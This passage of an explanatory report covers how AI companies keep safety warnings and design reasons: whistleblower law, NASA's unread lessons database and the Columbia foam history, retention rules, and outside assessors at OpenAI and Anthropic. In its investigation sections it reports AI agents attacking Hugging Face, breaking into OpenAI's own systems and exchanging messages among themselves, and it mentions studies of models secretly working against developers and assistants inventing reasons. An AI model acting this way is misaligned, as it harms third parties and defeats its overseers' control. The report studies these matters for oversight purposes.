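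If that account is accurate, OpenAI overruled the warning, and Congress learned of it from a newspaper.

### What the law protects in December 2026

California's SB 53 has protected some employees who report dangers since January 2026. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that their employer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

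She can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over her or the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update her monthly on what they are doing about her report, and brief their directors on such reports at least quarterly. The monthly update resembles the written answer in a warning record, but the law doesn't require the company to say what would make it reconsider.

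The engineer who wrote Warning 7 would probably qualify, because looking after the filter is her job and the danger is a biological weapon. She is only about half sure that the model's answers would help an attacker, so a court might have to decide whether that is reasonable cause. The biologist who read the answers would not qualify if the company had hired him as a contractor, nor would a salesperson who found the same problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who could use the law. The clause on danger would not have protected the OpenAI testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, because nobody could easily have linked flattery to 50 deaths.

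No federal whistleblower law is written specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal and note that federal law has used the same test for government employees for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Congress was still working on that bill in early December.

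*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes three broader bills before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. This would at least give a worried employee an official to call who understands the subject.

European law covers more people but fewer kinds of concern. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Someone who reports a danger that involves no breach may have no protection. The directive also protects people who go public as a last resort, if the authorities have taken no proper action within three months (six in some cases) or the danger is imminent. It works through member states' laws, so it would probably do little to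 protect an engineer in San Francisco.

| Law | Concerns it covers | Whom a person may tell | Contractors and former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic danger; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with power to act | Contractors left out; former staff not mentioned |
| Labor Law section 740, New York | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Both included |
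| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger, including to national security | People inside the company and authorities outside it | Contractors included in the defence-bill version |
| EU directive, with the AI Act | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | The company, then or instead an authority; the public as a last resort | Both included |

Someone fired for a report she made while employed can normally still sue. The last column matters more to someone who first speaks up after leaving, or whose former employer threatens her equity a year later. None of the American laws in the table protects talking to a journalist or an outside research group, so these laws probably would not have covered most of what OpenAI's three researchers say they did.

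Even a covered employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave a reason unrelated to her objections, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. In such cases, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

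### How much secrecy a company needs

AI companies have serious reasons to keep their staff quiet about some things. Publishing a way past a biology filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Describing a new training method could save a competitor or a foreign government a year of work. The three dismissed researchers themselves complain about a leak. In September, The Information reported on a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and Korbak and colleagues say the article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits.

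Another argument against leaks is that each one may make the next internal warning a little vaguer and harder to find. Researchers write more honestly when they expect only colleagues to read the result, and a company that fears leaks will show its research to fewer people, as Facebook did. But dismissals without a clear explanation and contracts that threaten people's savings have the same effect.

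The strength of these arguments depends on what the person leaving wants to say and to whom. Warning 7 contains the claim that the filter misses split requests, the manager's reasons for accepting the risk, and the 13 requests that got through. Only the requests themselves would help an attacker much. A state official could judge whether the company had behaved responsibly from the claim and the manager's reasons, and could read the requests in confidence if necessary. Secrecy therefore justifies not publishing the requests, but it is a poor reason to keep the whole record from a regulator.

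The need to protect designs and test data does not justify a lifelong ban on criticism, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects them. A non-disparagement clause mainly protects the company's reputation. Companies can reasonably want former employees to be fair, and they can answer unfair criticism in public, as Facebook did over the Instagram slide.

The public's interest is strongest when a company's statements differ from what its staff know. Nobody outside Facebook could have learned the size of cross-check from the website. An employee could have told the Oversight Board without copying any documents, if she had had a safe way to do so and the board had been able to demand the documents itself.

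### Before the last day

If the filter engineer still disagrees with the answer to Warning 7 and has four weeks left, she should act before she leaves, because SB 53 clearly protects her from retaliation while she is an employee and may not afterwards. She can raise the concern through the company's anonymous channel or write to the attorney general, and she doesn't need her manager's permission for either. After she leaves, she can still report a serious incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which takes such reports from any member of the public.

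She should see an employment lawyer before she signs anything, because the details depend on her contract and where she works. If the company offers an exit agreement, she needs to know whether it is offering new money, as Facebook offered Zhang, or threatening to take away pay she has already earned. She can ask for more time, and for a clause that lets her raise safety concerns with any authority and express opinions that reveal no secrets. A company that is sincere about openness should readily agree to that clause.

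A departing employee should not send files to her own email or copy them onto a personal laptop. Google cited the removal of confidential documents as a reason for firing Margaret Mitchell. Haugen copied far more, but she had lawyers and took her evidence to the SEC, and others should not assume they may do the same. American courts have ruled both ways in such cases, but they tend to be more lenient towards someone who took only what she needed for her complaint and showed it only to a lawyer or the authorities.

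The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a departing employee a narrower but safer route. She can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act does not cover a danger that breaks no law, the same gap Grassley's bill is meant to fill.

Good records inside the company reduce a departing employee's need to take documents with her. If the company numbers and dates her warning and answers it in writing, she needs to tell her lawyer little more than "Warning 7, 3 November 2026, overruled on 6 November". An investigator with legal powers can then demand that specific document, and the company would find it hard to deny that it exists. Zhang's readers had to rely on a leaked memo, and Haugen had to take the evidence out of the company herself.

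The engineer can also tell people why she is leaving. Leike did so in a few public sentences about computing power and priorities, without revealing any designs. Such a short statement won't teach her successor how the filter works, but it may prompt a director, a reporter or a regulator to ask what happened to her warning.

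## Keeping old records findable and in use

Even if a departing engineer leaves careful records, her successors may never open them. A lessons-learned system is meant to prevent this by putting such records in one searchable store. NASA has had one since the early 1990s, but auditors reported in two detailed reviews that NASA managers made little use of it.

### How NASA's lessons went unread

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes how a lesson got into the system. Someone submitted it to a committee at one of NASA's centres, which checked it, with a specialist's help if necessary, and turned it into a recommendation. A manager at the centre then cleared it with the export control, patent, legal and public relations staff. A second manager, at headquarters, reviewed it, and a curator uploaded it.

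All of this checking happened before the upload, and afterwards the lesson stayed in the database indefinitely without anyone checking whether it was still true. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed this out after surveying all of NASA's programme and project managers. By then the system held more than 900 lessons. According to GAO's *NASA* (2002), one official said reading them took about two weeks, and a manager complained of having to dig through irrelevant entries for a few "jewels". Of the managers, 58% said NASA's systems did not let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time. They learned mostly from project reviews and talking to colleagues.

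Some NASA managers were reluctant to submit their own mistakes to the agency's lessons database because they feared looking bad at their jobs. NASA counted how often people opened or searched the database, but not how often projects applied its lessons.

NASA then improved the search function. Ten years later, the Inspector General's auditors found that this had not helped much.

| | GAO, 2002 | Inspector General, 2012 |
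|---|---|---|
| Managers surveyed | All programme and project managers | 28 managers of missions launched from 2005 to 2011 |
| Use | 27% had not known that the system existed | 16 had used it, and 6 of them found it useful |
| Contributions | 23% had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 12 had contributed |
| Yearly cost | $50,000 to $100,000 | $782,000, including work at the centres |

One of the 28 managers said the team had found nothing useful but could say "that we had checked this box". Only ten knew that NASA required them to contribute lessons. NASA had also weakened the requirement. In 2002 and 2005 it required managers to record lessons at major milestones, but from 2007 they had to do so only when a project closed, by which time many of the people who remembered the early decisions had left the project.

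Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California received $70,000 for lessons-learned work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five, though some of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency. The laboratory's own lessons process, which applied to all its projects, probably mattered more than the budget.

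The auditors doubted that the system was worth its cost. NASA's chief engineer disagreed, citing monthly usage figures, but those figures could not settle the question because they also count managers who search for an hour and find nothing. Low use also doesn't prove that NASA had forgotten the lessons, since a manager may have heard the same advice from a colleague, although that works only while the colleague is still there.

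### How foam strikes became routine

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

The space shuttle's designers considered debris dangerous, and their specification did not allow the tank to shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how that concern faded. NASA replaced more than 300 damaged tiles after *Columbia*'s first flight in 1981. In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the tank joined the shuttle. NASA repaired the tiles and marked the problem as closed, but the closing documents did not mention fixing the foam. After a similar loss in 1992, one office called the shedding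 an accepted risk, and another said it posed no risk to flight safety.

By then shuttles had landed safely many times after foam strikes. Staff began to call the strikes "in-family", NASA's term for a problem that people had seen before, analysed and understood, although they still did not know why the foam came off.

In October 2002, foam from the bipod ramp hit one of *Atlantis*'s booster rockets. The group that studied launch photographs wanted to classify the strike as an anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve or prove harmless before the next flight. Managers instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although they planned to launch another shuttle on 10 November. They later moved the deadline past *Columbia*'s return. NASA's rules did not require prelaunch reviews to cover unfinished actions, and the documents from *Columbia*'s review do not mention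 this one.

The records that managers did consult made the danger look smaller than it was. Before the November flight, NASA's safety office put the chance that the ramp would keep its foam at 99%. The board later had NASA review its old photographs, which showed that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Nobody had noticed two of those losses before. NASA's problem database contained only the strikes that somebody had classed as anomalies, so the other strikes were missing from the trend.

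NASA's Hazard Report 37 covered debris. NASA required staff to revisit such reports when a design changed, but not when something went wrong, and nobody updated this one after debris struck *Atlantis*.

NASA seems to have forgotten one near-disaster. In December 1988 debris hit *Atlantis* during launch, and the next day mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. *Atlantis* landed with 707 marks on it and one tile missing. The commander later told the board investigating the loss of *Columbia* that hot gas might have burned through if the missing tile had not happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. In 2003 managers declined to request pictures of *Columbia* in orbit, and the board blamed a lack of "institutional memory" for their failure to consider the 1988 case. A search for foam would probably not have found that case, because the debris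 had most likely come from a booster's nose cap. NASA improved the nose cap material and closed the file, but nobody passed on the broader lesson that a debris strike could nearly destroy a shuttle.

Boeing engineers in California had some of the missing knowledge and could have been reached by telephone. Boeing had recently moved the work of estimating debris damage from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk, and had planned a transition, but the training was incomplete. *Columbia*'s last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They used a computer model to assess a piece of foam about 400 times larger than anything the model was designed for, and nobody asked the California engineers whether that was reasonable.

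### The lessons of *Challenger*

The commission on the 1986 *Challenger* accident asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but its head did not have that authority, and safety staff at the centres were still funded by the programmes they checked. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same weakness, and found managers again treating earlier safe flights as proof that the next one would be safe. Since 2001 the shuttle programme had also no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards that arise when the shuttle's parts interact.

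Engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia* first had to show that there was a danger, which was hard to do without the pictures. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who has studied the *Columbia* and *Challenger* accidents, says each resulted from a gradual slide with a long history. She recalls that days after the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said, "We were comfortable with it." Before the *Challenger* accident, she writes, his predecessor might have said the same about the eroded seals.

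Since 1996, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the *Challenger* accident through a seminar. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session shortly before the board reported. The board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents in this way to train new engineers or future managers.

Forgetting only partly explains the *Columbia* accident. Managers knew about the foam loss, had set a deadline for finding its cause and chose to fly before it was found. They were also under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. With a better archive, they could have seen the 1988 damage and the true rate of foam loss, but they could still have overruled that evidence. A rule that stopped the next launch when a safety action was overdue would probably have helped more.

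### Putting a record in the path of work

The simplest way for a safety team to show people a record while they are doing the work it concerns is to link to it there, so that nobody has to think of searching for it. The number of Record 14 should already be next to the chatbot filter's 0.3 threshold in the code, and the test can link to the record too. Each report of results from the standard set of 1,000 dangerous requests can include a line below the score: "This set contains no split requests. See Record 14." The product team that wanted a threshold of 0.5 would have read that line just as it was about to draw the wrong conclusion.

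People can ignore a link, so the company can also require a review before anybody weakens a safeguard. Most software teams already use tools that can block a change to a particular file until a named person approves it. For the threshold, that person would be the owner of Record 14. Before approving a change, she would go through the six questions and write down which of the record's assumptions no longer held.

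Some records need rereading even if nobody proposes changing the safeguard, because the conditions around it change. In 2003 NASA had 3,233 waivers accepting the risk from shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and more than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. At 20 minutes each, a company could reread 200 safety records in about 67 hours a year. A company with 5,000 should first retire the ones that no longer matter.

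Every open warning also needs an owner, but an owner and a deadline are not enough. The tank project at NASA had both, and the deadline was extended. For a serious warning, only somebody outside the project should be able to extend the deadline, and the warning should be on the agenda of every launch review until somebody answers it.

The evidence for these practices comes from accidents in which one of them was missing, and from organisations with good safety records that also do many other things.

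| Practice | Best evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linking code or a test to its reason | The missing reference in Ariane 5's code | No comparison of teams with and without links |
| Review before removing a safeguard | The Navy's submarine safety programme, where a manager needs an outside authority's approval to alter a requirement | The Navy also inspects and trains unusually thoroughly |
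| Scheduled rereading | NASA's unreviewed waivers | Nobody has linked them to the loss of *Columbia* |
| An owner for every open warning | The overdue action on foam | It had an owner, so this supports firm deadlines more than ownership |

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is probably the best example of the whole approach. It records the reasons for every technical requirement, its director serves for at least eight years, and headquarters staff regularly rotate into the field. By 2003 it had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme also had independent technical authority and encouraged dissent, so nobody can say how much of that success came from its records. An AI company could copy the record of reasons fairly easily, but few could promise that their head of safety will stay for eight years.

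### Asking a language model

Keyword search doesn't work for people who, like the product team, don't know the right word. A language model can often match a question to a record that uses different words. For example, it might connect "Can we raise the biology threshold?" with a note about splitting a dangerous request into laboratory questions.

Reasons scattered through old messages are harder to recover. *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs* (2024) presents a tool that extracts proposed solutions and the arguments about them from discussions attached to bug reports and feature requests in three open-source projects. Its F1 score was 65%, somewhat better than GPT-4's. F1 combines the share of the tool's findings that are correct with the share of the real reasons it finds. If both shares are 65%, about a third of the reasons it reports are wrong, and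 it misses about a third of the real ones.

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) tests five language models on 100 design problems from developers' online discussions, asking them for the reasons behind each decision. The models produced 63–72% of the reasons that human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' reasons matched an expert's. The researchers judged most of the others helpful, were unsure whether 4–5% were correct, and considered 2–3% potentially misleading.

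By that standard the models did well, but somebody trying to learn why a predecessor chose 0.3 needs the engineer's actual reason, and a sensible argument the engineer never made is no use to her. An invented reason is worse than a missing one because it stops people from looking further. Suppose nobody wrote the reason down, and the company's assistant replies that 0.3 was "a cautious default chosen before launch". This sounds right, and it would encourage the product team to raise the threshold. If the assistant had replied that it could find no recorded reason, somebody might have called the engineer.

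Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and would probably extract more of the recorded reasons, but they may also invent more convincing ones. An assistant can also quote a record that a later one has replaced, or attach a real reason to the wrong version of the filter. It should show the original passage, author, and date for each reason it gives, and say clearly when it has found nothing.

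In an afternoon, a company can test whether its AI assistant invents reasons for past decisions by asking it about 20 decisions with a recorded reason and 20 without one. If the assistant offers a reason for five of the 20 without one, engineers should not rely on its answers when deciding whether to change a safeguard. The company should also label anything the assistant writes as AI-generated before archiving it, because a later assistant may otherwise find a guess and cite it as evidence.

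A model may be more useful for noticing conflicts than for answering questions. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (2025) uses language models to search part of the history of the Linux operating system for changes whose reasons conflict. A similar tool could check each proposed change to a filter and attach any record that seems to give a reason against it. A false alarm would take the engineer a few minutes to read, but she may stop reading the attachments if most are irrelevant.

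### Records that a court may read

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant internal documents, which gives companies a reason to write less and delete sooner. Before its ignition-switch recall, General Motors went unusually far in controlling what staff wrote. A 2008 presentation advised them to write "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The company's inquiry found that some employees had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed its lawyers did not want any. Writing this way may keep embarrassing words from a jury, but it also makes the danger harder for an engineer's successor to recognize.

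The law also requires a company to stop deleting documents that may be relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation once it can reasonably expect one. The company's lawyers then send staff an instruction to keep those documents, called a legal hold. Google's internal chats used to disappear after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve chats for a lawsuit by Epic Games. The judge allowed the jury to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury ruled against Google.

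OpenAI came under the same duty to preserve records after its models attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. A legal hold cannot recover records that have already been deleted. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents misbehaving in late May, but the company did not discover its role in the attack until 20 July. At a company that deletes chats after 30 days, the messages from May would have been gone by the end of June, before anybody knew that they mattered, and staff investigating a new alert could not have read them either.

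Lawyers who favour short retention are right that a record can be used against the company that kept it. If the chatbot company releases its new model and somebody uses it to make a weapon, Warning 7 will show that a manager knew about the gap in the filter and accepted it. But it will also show that he consulted two more biologists within three days and explained his decision. Without the record, the engineer could still testify that she had warned him, and the company would have to rely on his memory to show how he responded.

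A reasonable compromise is to keep different kinds of document for different periods. The company can delete ordinary chats after a few months, unless there is a legal hold, if staff first copy any safety decision or warning into a proper record. It should keep those records while the safeguards they concern are in use and for several years afterwards. If the period began when each record was written, the company would first delete the reasons for its oldest safeguards, which the fewest people remember. Lawyers can also teach staff to write facts, evidence and degrees of confidence, which hold up better in court than exaggeration or euphemism. They should not route every warning through the legal department to keep it confidential, because engineers may then be unable to read it.

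### Fewer readers after a leak

Leaks can also lead companies to restrict access to their records. In October 2021, weeks after newspapers began publishing the documents that Frances Haugen had copied, Facebook made some of its internal discussion groups on platform safety and elections private. The company had a reason, since almost any employee could previously have copied the same material. But someone outside those groups who was starting a new product could no longer come across a warning there about an old one, and might not know whom to ask.

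The chatbot company could instead restrict only the 13 requests that got through the filter and let all technical staff read the rest of Warning 7. If the company's assistant searches only records the person asking is allowed to read, it may report that there are no warnings about the filter when there are three. It should reply that restricted records exist and give the owner's name.

### Auditing an archive

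An auditor can learn little from the number of records or visits. These checks are more revealing, and most take less than a day.

| Check | Archive in use | Dead archive |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds records | Several teams, throughout the year | One keen team, or everybody in the week before an audit |
| Corrections | People have updated or retired some records this quarter | Every record is as its author left it |
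| References from outside | Code, test reports and engineering rules cite record numbers | Nothing outside the archive mentions it |
| Overdue items | Few, and each owner can explain the delay | Deadlines that have moved several times |
| Results | Staff can name a decision that a record changed | Managers offer a count of page views |

NASA's system would have done badly on several of these. Of the 84 lessons that its centres and headquarters added from 2006 to 2009, 47 came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and six of ten centres did not link lessons to their engineering standards. One bad sign is not conclusive, though. The Kennedy Space Center's increase from four lessons in the previous four years to 80 in 2010 looks suspicious, but 78 of the 80 concerned the shuttle, which was about to retire.

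The auditor can also test the archive. She asks an engineer who joined last month to find out why the threshold is 0.3, and watches where he looks. Then, with the head of safety's agreement, she proposes raising it to 0.5 and waits to see whether anybody mentions split requests. In case nobody mentions them, she should arrange in advance for someone to stop the change before it reaches users.

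## Keeping copies outside the company

Even a company with orderly safety records can later restrict or rewrite them, or go out of business. The records are safer if someone outside the company also has a copy. But outsiders usually get an edited version, on terms the company sets.

| Holder | What they usually have | Who can alter or redact it | How long it lasts | Does it include dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
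| The public | System cards, safety frameworks, risk reports | The company, which can also replace them later | As long as somebody keeps a copy | Rarely |
| Regulators | Frameworks, incident reports, technical documents on request | The company writes them, but has less freedom to redact | Often five or ten years by law | Only if an employee reports it |
| Embedded assessors | Test results, transcripts, notes of interviews | The company, before publication | Depends on the contract | The assessors' own, and seldom that of employees |
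| Independent archivists | Old versions of public pages | The archivist, though a company can ask for removal | As long as the project has money | Only what somebody has already published |

### What companies publish

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, the company retrained a copy to make it as dangerous as possible, and asked outside reviewers, including METR, to criticise its method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company used a paper and the model's system card to record which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This is close to a warning record, which is unusual in a public document.

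The public can't see how OpenAI's paper changed under criticism. METR (2025) had compared an early draft with the published version to show how the company responded to one recommendation. OpenAI treats unreleased drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so, and says its conclusions stayed the same.

A safety framework records rules more than individual decisions. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which risks the company tracks, what level of ability triggers extra safeguards, and who advises and decides. It also explains some changes, such as OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under the framework and handle that risk through other policies. But OpenAI gave no such explanation for dropping its promise about specially trained models, which Steven Adler noticed was missing.

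OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's critical level for hacking, and describes what a model at that level can do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation that controls the company, had earlier made two formal requests for a model to be delayed. This came out in courtroom testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, but the dates of the requests and the reasons for them are still not public.

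METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

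The public wording left out most of Anthropic's doubt about its estimate, which a successor would need to know about to judge how far to trust the figure. The wording was still defensible, since Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. Companies have an obvious motive to write this way, and regulation may add another. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* distinguishes the Preparedness Framework, which covers internal practice, from a second public document focused on specific legal obligations. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter companies from making claims up but still lets them leave a lot out.

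### What the law makes companies keep

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep their technical and quality-management documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. This rule does not cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. If a provider goes bankrupt or ceases activity before the ten years are up, its documents must still be available, under conditions that each member state must set. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

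A different article requires developers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years. The documentation must include key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". Of these laws, this comes closest to requiring a copy of design rationale outside the company, though the representative may be the developer's own subsidiary or a firm it pays. The required rationale concerns the model and its training, so the documentation need not explain why a filter's threshold was chosen. The bankruptcy provision does not cover these models.

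Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise more. For the most capable models, they agree to keep descriptions of the design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years. They also agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to compile that information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. That could be difficult if the people who knew where it was have left.

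Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it has to publish. It must then describe what it removed, explain why as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. This requirement does not preserve doubts that the developer never wrote down.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 had a stronger rule, which required developers to keep their full safety protocols and test records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of the act with provisions close to California's. If a developer published a redacted safety report in 2027 and withdrew the model in 2034, a five-year period starting at publication would end in 2032, while the model was still in use. The original rule would have protected the records until 2039.

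| Rule | Models or systems covered | How long | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses such as hiring, and some regulated products | 10 years from going on the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, representatives | General-purpose models from outside the EU | 10 years from going on the market | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
| Code of Practice | Signatories' general-purpose models with systemic risk | At least 10 years from going on the market | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
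| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 5 years, for redacted material | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Models of the same size | Close to California's rule | January 2027 |

None of these rules explicitly requires a company to keep its employees' objections. Regulators' copies are also hard for anyone else to obtain. California, for example, exempts the most sensitive reports it receives under SB 53 from public-records requests.

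### Six days at OpenAI

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the researchers back twice in August, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set. They spent six days there in all.

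They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could also question staff. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the final week. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. Their seven questions were all about the agents and the test the agents were taking. The report therefore does not establish whether the staff who handled the alert on 27 June knew what colleagues had seen in May.

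Some of the evidence had also been lost. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system where agents had been leaving messages, which erased all the messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept the company's assurance that they had missed nothing critical.

OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text.

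Outsiders still learned a good deal from the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues at least describe the instructions. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI let the outside researchers in voluntarily and did not have to publish so much detail itself.

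### Longer stays at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's work at Anthropic was more in-depth. Its staff were there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They took no payment. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access like an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

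METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason if the evidence concerned training methods. Readers can't tell whether it did, but they know evidence is missing because METR had the right to tell them and listed which important items it could and could not discuss.

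METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in its reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Few published documents record a disagreement about reasons so clearly. But the review records METR's objection, and would not necessarily show whether any Anthropic employee had raised the same one.

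OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
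| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models used only inside the company |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak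 to more people.

These limits block assessors' access to much of what a safety team has never written down. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform the company before any substantial discussion. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer whose warning was overruled would be unlikely to take it to an assessor on those terms, particularly so soon after the October dismissals.

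The agreements are still an improvement. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval for anything they published, and the contract terms were confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limits publicly. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so the managers whose work it assesses won't be the only people at OpenAI with a copy, though the copy will stay within OpenAI's foundation.

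### Whether assessors can be relied on

An assessor needs the company's permission to come back. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they write that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but a team or its managers may have changed by the time the finding comes out.

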